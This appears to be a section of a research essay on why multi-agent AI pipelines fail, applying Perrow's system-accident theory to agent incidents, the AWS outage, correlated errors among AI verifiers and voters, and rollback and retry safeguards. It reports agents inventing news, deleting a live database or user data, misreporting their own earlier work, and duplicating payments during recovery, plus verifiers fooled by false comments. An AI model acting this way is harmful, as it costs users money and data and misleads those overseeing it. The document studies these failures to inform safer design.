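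Wu argues that incidents arise at the "seams" between components, such as the seam between a list of jobs and the schedule that starts them. Wu writes that "no individual failing part was complex" and that each part was correct on its own. This is close to Perrow's idea of a complex interaction, and several of the incidents fit that idea well.

One failure began when a malformed character in a note cut short a request to a language model, producing an error message. A logging function wrote the message to the same channel as the job's results, so the next program stored it as if it were a result. A second model, looking for themes in the stored results, found error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) The assistant sent this invented news to its owner as a routine digest. Each fault was harmless or obvious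 on its own, but nobody had anticipated that together they would produce a plausible article. Sending log messages to a different channel was enough to stop the error from spreading.

In another incident, an agent wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which it was using for notes. The assistant's software reserves that file as a control. If the file contains text, the software tells the model to reply with a fixed code word when nothing needs attention, and another program deletes the code word from outgoing messages. The owner received no replies for 13 hours. Perrow listed controls with several functions among the signs of complexity, and this file both stored the agent's notes and affected whether the owner received replies.

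The 60-day incident was a failing backup. The computer's privacy rules blocked the backup program from reading a disk and also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned nothing, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. This was a common-mode failure, because one cause disabled both the backup and the tools for diagnosing it.

The job that never ran had at least four causes, but it is still a component failure because each cause had a predictable effect. Someone forgot to add the job to the schedule, so it never ran, and three small bugs kept the checks from reporting the omission.

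To prevent such omissions, Wu built a tool that compared the list of jobs with the schedule and could correct the schedule. Because of a format mismatch, the tool created a duplicate entry, which recurred three times until Wu stopped the tool from making changes during an audit. This supports, in a small way, Perrow's warning that safety features add complexity of their own.

Wu also gives some direct evidence of what people had anticipated. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents, in 12 cases because nobody had thought of that kind of problem. But an unforeseen kind of fault need not involve an unforeseen interaction. Wu's choice of incidents also partly explains why the checks could not have fully caught any of them, since problems that the checks did catch never became silent failures.

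The investigation method may exaggerate how often several causes combined. For each incident, Wu had to identify a trigger, something that spread the problem, and something that hid it, so a full report always lists at least three contributing factors. Wu and an AI assistant, again Claude, classified the incidents without an outside reviewer, and Claude also helped write the paper. The individual chains of events are therefore better evidence than the totals.

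### An outage without language models

The kind of accident Perrow described can happen without language models. One of the clearest recent examples is the outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it happened.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which works like an address book for the internet. A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for these addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. AWS ran three independent copies so that the system would keep working if one failed. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

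1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then met unusual delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check no longer held, but it did not check again.
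5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Programs that tried to open a new connection failed at once. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and fixed it by 2:25 a.m., but the outage lasted until 2:20 that afternoon.

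One reason was EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software must regularly renew a lease on each physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. During the outage, many leases expired. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

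The recovery then caused further trouble. New servers started before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks sometimes failed on working equipment. The checks took this equipment out of service and put it back when the next test succeeded, and this cycle overloaded the health-check system. Engineers restored the lost capacity by switching off the automatic response.

Two smaller effects show how hard the connections were to see. Some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not log in, wherever they were in the world, because a defect made every region depend on a login service in Virginia. AWS had also designed its support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to answer, but it answered with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Zhou and colleagues' agents had a similar weakness with incomplete messages.

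The outage meets both parts of Perrow's description, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A delay, an outdated check and a clean-up combined in a way that neither the design nor the recovery procedures allowed for, and the effects spread faster than engineers could understand them. A careful reviewer might still have found the flaw in the check beforehand.

In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), a vice president at the network company Cisco sees the same pattern in two other 2025 outages, at Azure Front Door and Cloudflare. The vice president predicts that it will also occur with agents that manage computer systems, but the agent incident in the article is hypothetical.

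### Sorting the cases

| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 61 failed runs with one recorded fault | Probably component failures | A wrong belief or decision passed along the intended route |
| 34 failed runs with two independent faults | Undecidable | The annotations do not establish whether the faults interacted or what designers had anticipated |
| The renamed colleague | Undecidable | The renaming may have had no effect on the outcome |
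| MAST's 1,642 runs | Undecidable | The labels describe symptoms |
| Telukunta and colleagues' 62 failures | Undecidable as a group | Involving two layers does not require an unanticipated interaction |
| The assistant's shifted fields | Component failure | One missing line displaced the rest in a predictable way |
| The assistant's job that never ran | Component failure | Four faults, each with its expected consequence |
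| The invented platform crisis | System accident | Logging, storage and a language model combined to turn an error into news |
| The silence after the HEARTBEAT.md note | System accident | The agent's notes activated a control that blocked all replies |
| The 60-day backup failure | System accident | One restriction blocked both the backup and its diagnosis |
| The duplicate schedule entries | System accident | A safeguard reacted to a format mismatch by creating new errors |
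| The AWS outage | System accident | Redundant programs and a clean-up deleted the active addresses |

Ordinary software was at least as important as the language models in the assistant's four system accidents. Two of the accidents, the backup failure and the duplicate entries, involved no mistake by a language model. The components interacted through files, schedules, permissions and logs, which a diagram of agents exchanging messages would probably leave out.

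None of the four did much harm, and Perrow would probably have called them incidents rather than accidents. They show that his mechanism can occur in a system built around agents, but not that it leads to disasters there.

### What the missing cases hide

These cases are not a representative sample. The 95 runs come from short tests in isolated environments, where a fault cannot stay hidden for 60 days. Wu's incidents come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and they exclude any failures still undetected. Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies are reluctant to publish their failures because doing so damages their reputation. AWS publishes its accounts voluntarily, but its *Post-Event Summaries* page commits it to doing so only for failures that broadly and significantly affect customers.

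Larger collections have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of agent-related events, including a coding agent's deletion of a live database. No attacker was involved in 92 of the events, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. People seldom publish reports of harmless mistakes, so this 95% can't be taken as the share of all agent mistakes that cause harm. Kumar and colleagues also note that successful safeguards rarely appear in such records. They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also relies on problems that users chose to report, 170 of which involved lost data.

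The most serious gap is that the records don't give the total number of runs from which the failures came. Three wrong payments would be alarming among 300 invoices but might be a good record among three million. Without that total, nobody can tell how often pipelines fail, whether they fail more often than single agents, or whether system accidents are becoming more common. Comparing the records alone can mislead. Among the registry's records of actions by generative AI systems, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those with assistants. But most of the assistant records are weaknesses that researchers found and disclosed before anyone came to harm, so the difference does not show that autonomy is more dangerous.

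The proportions in the table also don't show how often each kind of failure occurs, because component failures are easier to recognise. An investigator can often find one mistake in one trajectory and stop there. Recognising a system accident requires comparing records from several programs and knowing what their designers expected. The people who compiled the collections have therefore probably recorded some system accidents as a single agent's mistake, just as they blamed individual agents for runs that a content filter had ended.

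## Do verifiers, critics and votes make a pipeline safer or more complex?

Wu's tool for repairing the assistant's schedule was a safeguard that created new errors. Designers of agent pipelines can also add an agent that checks another agent's work, let several agents argue, or have them vote. These safeguards are all forms of redundancy, which engineers have trusted for decades but Perrow distrusted. Much of the disagreement is about whether the extra parts fail independently, which researchers have now measured for language models.

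### The quarrel over redundancy

A system is redundant if it has a spare part to do a job when the main one fails. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 proposed giving the same data to several unreliable machines and accepting the result most of them produced. Redundancy lets engineers claim levels of reliability they could never demonstrate in a laboratory. For example, if each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

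Perrow replied that spare parts create new interactions. They also need another device to detect a failure and switch over. Backing up that device would require yet another to manage the backup, so at some point the system depends on a single part that has to work. According to Downer, Perrow thought the Space Shuttle had so much redundancy that even its designers could not predict its behaviour.

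Backup parts can also hide faults. In the 1990s, US aviation regulators worried about a backup component in the Boeing 737's rudder control that moved so rarely that it could break without anyone knowing. Redundancy can also lead people to dismiss a true warning. Airlines taught pilots to treat signs of failure in all four engines as an instrument fault, until volcanic ash stopped all four engines on a British Airways 747 in 1982.

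Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied these objections to guards at nuclear sites. He warned that hiring more guards, the obvious response to the attacks of September 2001, could reduce security in three ways. Each new guard might be a traitor who helps attackers defeat all the others (a common-mode error). Guards may also make less effort when they expect colleagues to do the job (shirking), and managers who feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation). Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects shirking in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft without noticing that some switches were upside down.

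Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, objected that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a simulation. Common-mode errors reduced security as the guard force grew, and shirking reduced it further, but overcompensation alone did not reduce it. The simulation assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number grew, and this assumption accounts for much of the result.

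The problem of common-mode errors applies directly to agents, while shirking and overcompensation are more likely among the people who work with them. An employee who knows that three agents have approved an invoice may shirk by reading it less carefully, and the company may overcompensate by raising the limit for automatic payments.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose the company adds three agents to check account numbers against the scanned invoice, and each misses 10% of the wrong numbers. If their misses are independent, the share of wrong numbers that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

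Suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses have a cause that defeats all three, such as a smudge that makes a 7 look exactly like a 1. Those causes make all three miss the same 2% of the wrong numbers. Their other misses coincide by chance on about another 0.05%, so the total is about twenty times the figure for independent checkers.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
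|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

The second checker is still worth having, because it removes almost three quarters of the misses. Nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared cause, so more checkers of the same kind would catch almost none of them.

Votes follow a similar pattern. If three voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

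0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If eleven voters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority would be right 98.8% of the time. If half of each voter's errors come from a shared cause, the majority of three voters is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 90%. If the voters always make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one voter.

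Voting can also reduce accuracy. Three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. Weak voters can also outvote a strong one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that 15 models answered between 57.7% and 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. If the best of them voted with two independent models that were each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right only 87.0% of the time.

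Researchers often summarise the effect of shared errors as an effective number of votes, N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives an example in which eight attempts at a mathematics problem, with an error correlation of 0.3, are worth 2.6 independent votes. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as working backwards, did not solve the problem of shared errors.

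This formula describes how steady the vote is, which differs slightly from how often it is right. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a majority vote with very many voters fails only when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 70% of a model's attempts read a particular smudged 7 as a 1, asking it a hundred times will make the wrong answer look almost certain. Repetition helps if 70% of the attempts read the digit correctly.

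### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams to do the same job would fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All 27 passed 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran them on a million random inputs.

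The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer measured the angle at one of the points and forgot that it could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

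Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers could not calculate the reliability of multiple versions by assuming independence, but not that multiple versions were useless. The repeat with coding agents, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes, supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found 429 joint failures among 48 programs, against 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

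Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same inputs.

A larger experiment found a smaller benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. Programs that looked different often failed the same tests, and changing the programming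 language or the prompt helped much less than changing the model.

### How often language models share mistakes

Asking the same model again adds very little information. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. When one model judged the same item repeatedly, the median correlation between its underlying judgements was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes brought almost no benefit.

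For openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. Under Li and Hai's simplest model, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, an infinite number of voters would still be wrong 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for a single voter. Using different models is therefore much better than repeating one, but it removes only about a third of the errors in this example.

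*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cite. Its well-known finding that two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong comes from 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, where random guessing would give 33%. In a separate set, of 349 models, agreement was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

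Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong. A badly worded question can have the same effect. Knowing this does not help a designer much, though, because real invoices and specifications can also mislead every reader in the same way.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human range comes from other research and any two sensible forecasters will miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The models are older, but the link between accuracy and agreement gives no reason to expect newer ones to share fewer mistakes.

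### What a verifier can catch

A verifier reads another agent's output and accepts or rejects it. The errors it can catch depend largely on the information it receives. In the invoice pipeline, a verifier that sees only the overwritten supplier record cannot detect the wrong account number, however capable it is.

A verifier also passes mistakes it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models to grade others without an answer key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underrated more accurate models by rejecting correct answers to questions the graders had got wrong.

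Verifiers are better at spotting errors that look odd. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, most systems coped better with syntax errors than with well-formed code that did the wrong thing. In three of the six systems, putting more errors into each message improved the results, because the other agents noticed them and asked for a correction. But a false comment that a bug had been fixed could mislead all six systems. In the published example, an agent found the bug when there was no comment and approved the code when there was one.

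Verifiers also raise false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 invoices contain an error, and a verifier catches 90% of these but also rejects 5% of the good ones. It will stop 90 bad invoices and 495 good ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. Someone has to sort through the alarms and may soon start to ignore them.

### Critics that can change the work

Unlike a verifier, a critic also proposes corrections, so it can save a run that a verifier would only stop. But it can also replace good work with bad, which may be why factual accuracy slipped in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains.

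Huang and colleagues tested two such protections. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's instructions that lets the agent dispute what it receives from others. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that a three-agent chain solved, first without a planted fault, then with faulty instructions for the programmer, and finally with errors inserted into the programmer's messages.

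| Protection | No planted fault | Faulty instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With faulty instructions, the two protections together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%, the paper's headline figure. With altered messages, they recovered 93% of the loss. These are large effects for a chain, the arrangement that suffered most from faults.

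The protections helped much less in the first column, where no fault was planted. The chain failed on about 39 problems because of its own mistakes, and the two protections together reduced this by one. The Challenger alone made the results slightly worse. A planted fault is an error that the other agents would not have made, so they can more easily notice it. But when the agents share a weakness, the critic has it too. The 96.4% is therefore good evidence that critics can contain one faulty agent, but not that they can correct the errors a pipeline makes when every agent is working normally.

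Every message also passes through the Inspector. The faulty agent in this experiment was always the programmer, so the results don't show how much damage a faulty Inspector would do. Xie and colleagues' results for errors at the centre of a star-shaped network suggest the damage could be considerable.

### Votes and where to take them

In a vote, several agents do the same task separately and a simple program counts their answers. Voting is good at removing occasional slips, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. It also needs answers that a program can easily compare, such as account numbers, so it is hard to use for reports that are each worded differently.

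A majority vote can be more accurate than every individual voter, even when the voters' errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three methods to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method.

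A simple majority is often the wrong rule, however, because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. Paying the wrong account is much worse than holding a correct payment for a day, so the company might pay only if all three agents approve. In Li and Hai's data, setting the number of approvals according to the harm from each mistake reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also allowing for correlated errors increased the reduction to about 16%. Requiring unanimity still gives less protection than it seems to. If agents agree more closely on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can even be evidence that a case is bad.

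In a long task, voting at every step works much better than voting once at the end. In the earlier example of 50 steps with 99% reliability each, a single agent completes about 60% of runs if errors are independent. Having three agents do the whole task and taking a majority at the end raises this to only about 66%, assuming that the failed runs agree on a wrong answer. If the three agents vote at every step instead, the chance of a wrong majority at any one step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and 98.5% of runs succeed, because an early slip is usually outvoted before it can affect later steps.

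Shared errors accumulate, though. If a fifth of the errors at each step have a cause common to all three agents, success over 50 steps falls from 98.5% to about 90%. Over 1,000 steps it falls from 74% to 11%. Voting at every step works best for tasks that divide into small steps with answers that a program can compare. It works only if the vote comes before any irreversible action, such as a payment.

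### Debate compared with voting

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. A judge or a vote usually decides the final answer. Unlike in a plain vote, one agent with better evidence can persuade the rest. Suppose two agents read the smudged digit as a 1, while a third has seen the old supplier record with a 7. The third agent would lose a vote, but in a debate it could mention the record.

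The same exchange can destroy the independence that makes a vote useful. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and two of them adopt the first one's answer, their unanimous vote is right only 80% of the time. Agents that share a model may also get stuck repeating the same arguments. Huang and colleagues thought this explained why planted errors sometimes improved the results of a debating system, since an obvious mistake pushed the discussion in a new direction.

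Debate does not consistently beat voting or repeated sampling from one model, according to Niu and colleagues, who cite experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Smit and colleagues. The result depends on the task and on how the debate is set up. Debate seems most useful when the agents have different evidence. If they all read the same invoice and use the same model, a vote takes less compute and exposes fewer agents to one another's mistakes.

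*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes another option, which is to examine the agents' arguments. Voters with a shared bias can behave like an echo chamber, and the vote count is then a poor measure of how good their reasons are. An auditor might notice that ten agents all relied on the same doubtful reading. But if the auditor is also a language model, it may find the same faulty reasoning convincing.

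### The case for an imperfect check

Most of these problems arise when language models check other language models. The case for an AI check is stronger when a person does the work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) responds to a test of laboratory safety in which models failed to identify more than 70% of hazards. The researchers who ran the test concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy. Radpour argues that this conclusion would hold only if the model worked alone.

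If a person notices 80% of hazards and a model independently notices 70%, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of them, so together they catch 94%. A tired person who notices only 50% would catch 85% with the same model. Radpour expects their misses to overlap less because people get tired and grow used to danger, whereas models fail for other reasons. Radpour supports this with a clinical study in which AI assistance reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

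The 94% assumes that the person acts on every correct warning and stays as alert as before. If the model noticed only hazards that the person would have caught anyway, the total would remain 80%. Over-reliance would also reduce the benefit, but the person's own detection rate would have to fall from 80% to 33% before the pair did worse than the person had done alone. That calculation still assumes that the person and the model miss hazards independently, which becomes less plausible as people defer to the model. Radpour regards uncritical deference as the most dangerous case.

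### Conditions for a useful check

The most important condition is independent evidence. A second reading of the scan by a different model might catch a slip, but the old supplier record is better because it does not depend on the smudge. For code, running the program is often more informative than asking another agent to read it. One of Huang and colleagues' chains used an external compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and errors that broke the rules of the language had very little effect on that chain.

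The check must also have the authority to stop the run. In most of the 95 failed runs, agents had evidence of an error but the work continued. Older safety systems make the stop automatic. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system near Gothenburg in which two separately written programs had to agree, and the signals turned red if they did not. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the system that moved the wing flaps and slats. Both systems could respond without determining which program was right, but they relied on having a safe state to fall back on. The invoice pipeline has such a state only before it pays.

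A check should be simpler than the work it checks. Otherwise its own faults may be as hard to find as those it was meant to catch. Engineers hope that simple checks will avoid Perrow's regress of devices that watch other devices, though Downer warns that such devices tend to become complicated themselves. A check that only stops a run is also simpler than one that corrects it. For example, a program that can only hold a payment cannot write a new error into the supplier record.

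In the invoice pipeline, a few lines of ordinary code could meet all three conditions. Before the third agent overwrites anything, the code would compare the new account number with the old one and block both the update and the payment if they differ. This would catch the misread 7 without another language model. It would also block updates and payments for every supplier who really had changed banks, and it couldn't check new suppliers because they have no earlier record, so the company would still need another way to confirm those accounts.

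## Do sandboxes, rollback and undo loosen the coupling?

Without an undo, a check can protect the invoice pipeline's money only before the fourth agent pays. If the company could reverse any payment for two days, it would have two days to find a mistake, even though the pipeline never paused. In that sense, an undo restores slack after the action, whereas the slack in Perrow's account of tight coupling mostly exists before the damage, as spare equipment or a few minutes to think.

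An undo works only if it reaches everything the action changed and somebody notices the mistake in time. If there is a 10% chance each day that someone notices a wrong payment, people will catch 19% of wrong payments within two days and 96% within thirty. One silent failure in Wu's assistant lasted 60 days. An undo loosens the coupling by giving people more time to correct a mistake, but the agents still have no independent evidence that the account number is wrong.

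### Holding an action back

An action is easiest to undo before it has affected anything outside the pipeline. In a sandbox, which is an isolated environment, the agents would work on a copy of the supplier database and send payments to a simulated bank. Mistakes there normally do no harm outside the sandbox, although a sandbox can fail to contain an agent. The pipeline eventually has to leave the sandbox to pay the supplier.

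In a dry run, the fourth agent prepares a real payment and the payment program reports what it would do, but sends nothing. The agent may word its request differently the second time, so the program should save the request it tested and send that one. With delayed commitment, the program accepts the payment but waits before sending it, for example for a day, and anyone can cancel it in the meantime.

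Databases have long offered transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the third agent changed a supplier's address and account number in one transaction and the program crashed halfway, the database would keep the old versions of both. But the company's database cannot include the bank in its transaction, so the usual solution is to hold the payment until everything else has succeeded.

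*Cordon* (2026) records an agent's changes to files and data in a form it can reverse, and queues actions that affect outside systems. At the end of the task, it checks the queued actions, their permissions and the results they depend on as one unit, and releases the actions only if they pass. Once it releases them, it no longer treats them as recoverable. Atomix, another 2026 system, also holds back irreversible actions and tries to reverse the others, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026).

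A wrong account number would pass Cordon's check unless a rule compared it with other evidence. Holding actions back is also hard when a later step needs the result. The fifth agent can't include the bank's confirmation in its report if the payment is still in a queue.

### Going back to a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to that state. The company could save the supplier database and the agents' records every night, then restore them if someone found a wrong account number the next day.

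If the pipeline then reprocessed the invoice, the first agent would look at the same smudge and might well make the same mistake. Restoring an agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed. Rollback is most useful for faults that are unlikely to recur, such as a lost connection.

Other agents may also have acted since the snapshot. Restoring last night's supplier database would remove every correct update made today along with the wrong one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of such problems from 12 agent tools and frameworks. Users of Cursor, a coding tool, reported that undoing one agent's changes also reverted the work of unrelated agents. A related problem arises when other parts of a workflow have already used the result that a rollback would remove, and a system called DART checks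 for this.

A rollback also doesn't undo actions in outside services. If the fourth agent has made a payment and is restored from an earlier snapshot, it has no record of the payment, but the bank still has the transaction. AgentRewind, a 2026 system, restores the agent's memory and files but treats outside calls as irreversible. When the agent reaches one of these calls again, the system supplies the recorded result without repeating the call.

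Few research projects provide even basic rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### Compensating for what has already happened

When a system can't reverse an action, it may be able to offset it with another. A saga is a chain of steps, each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. In the invoice pipeline, the company would send a correction to the accounts department, ask for the payment back, and restore the old account number in the supplier record.

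Each of these actions can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* points out that a compensating action needs its own permissions and may not reverse every consequence. The bank may refuse the request, or the recipient may have spent the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can unsend an email, and that compensation becomes harder when several agents act at once. If another agent has already used the fifth agent's report to forecast next month's cash, that forecast must be corrected too.

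SagaLLM, introduced in 2025, brought sagas to language-model agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises it for relying on a language model to find the compensating action for each tool, since the model may invent one that doesn't work. RAC instead bases compensation on a log of what the agent has done. The log helps with choosing the right compensation, but it doesn't ensure that the compensation will succeed, for example that a bank will return a payment.

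### Paying twice

Retrying a failed action is the simplest form of recovery, but if a payment went through and only the bank's confirmation was lost, retrying pays the supplier twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request. If the retry carries the same key, the bank returns the first result instead of paying again.

A conventional program can easily send the same key twice, but an agent may create a new one. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes while handling the receipt. The software restores the agent to a snapshot from before the transfer, and the agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank has never seen that number, so it sends another $500. In a test with simulated services, all 10 runs with a restore repeated an action that had already succeeded, and none of the 10 runs without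 one did. The researchers arranged for the restore to happen at the worst moment, so the test shows how the error can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

An agent can also process the same purchase twice without a crash. In a case from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a model correctly processed a $15.50 purchase and awarded the customer 155 loyalty points. The simulated customer then pressed it for details that the tools had not provided. The model wrongly said it had made up the earlier result, and later ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and brought the customer's points to 310. The automatic checks of the agent's actions, their order and its answers all passed, and only the check of the final balance caught the duplicate.

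*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) estimates how often recovery does harm when the fault arises on its own. It uses recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email, payment and other services. The agents wrote small programs that made several changes in a row. When a program failed halfway, the earlier changes remained, and the agent usually rewrote the program and ran it again.

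Trofimov and Novikov examined a sample of 143 recoveries in which the database confirmed that some changes had gone through. Thirty of the recoveries did further harm, and none of those 30 agents repaired it. After adjusting for sampling, they estimated the rate of harmful recoveries at 24.6%, with a range of about 16% to 34%. Of the 30, 20 duplicated something, four deleted the user's data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs used older or smaller models, and the new mistakes might have happened without a failure. A monitor that looks only for repeated actions would still miss much of this harm. The rule they tested detected 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries.

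### When checking first is not enough

A careful agent might check whether a payment went through before retrying it. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models. The agents billed customers, sent messages and released software while the services lost, delayed or duplicated some of their requests.

When the service had carried out the action and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they almost always checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing, and tried again before the first request arrived. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%. The agent received no error message, so it had no reason to check.

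Li proved that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check returns the same result as it would if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually retries a lost request therefore also retries a delayed one, if the delay is long enough. Waiting before the check is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

The table compares waiting with keys. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task without duplicating anything. The delay was either fixed at 90 seconds or varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The times are in simulated minutes.

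| Remedy | Success, 90-second delay | Success, variable delay | Average time, variable delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys for every action, attached automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting is slack in Perrow's sense, and it works very well when the delay is short and known. When the delay is unpredictable, a key gives better protection and takes much less time. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplication rate fell from 28% to 4%. The company can't make this change alone, because the bank has to recognise the keys.

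Keys helped much less in a small trial by Trofimov and Novikov. Using one small model on 17 failed programs, they found harmful recoveries in 6 cases without keys, 5 with keys, and 7 when the software also rejected any change without a key. The model often gave a repeated action a new key. Trofimov and Novikov also cite Rubicon, a study of recovery after crashes, in which agents made up a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries. Li's agents may have done better because they could usually see their first request and only had to repeat it. An agent that rewrites a whole program or restarts after a crash has more trouble recognising that it is repeating an action.

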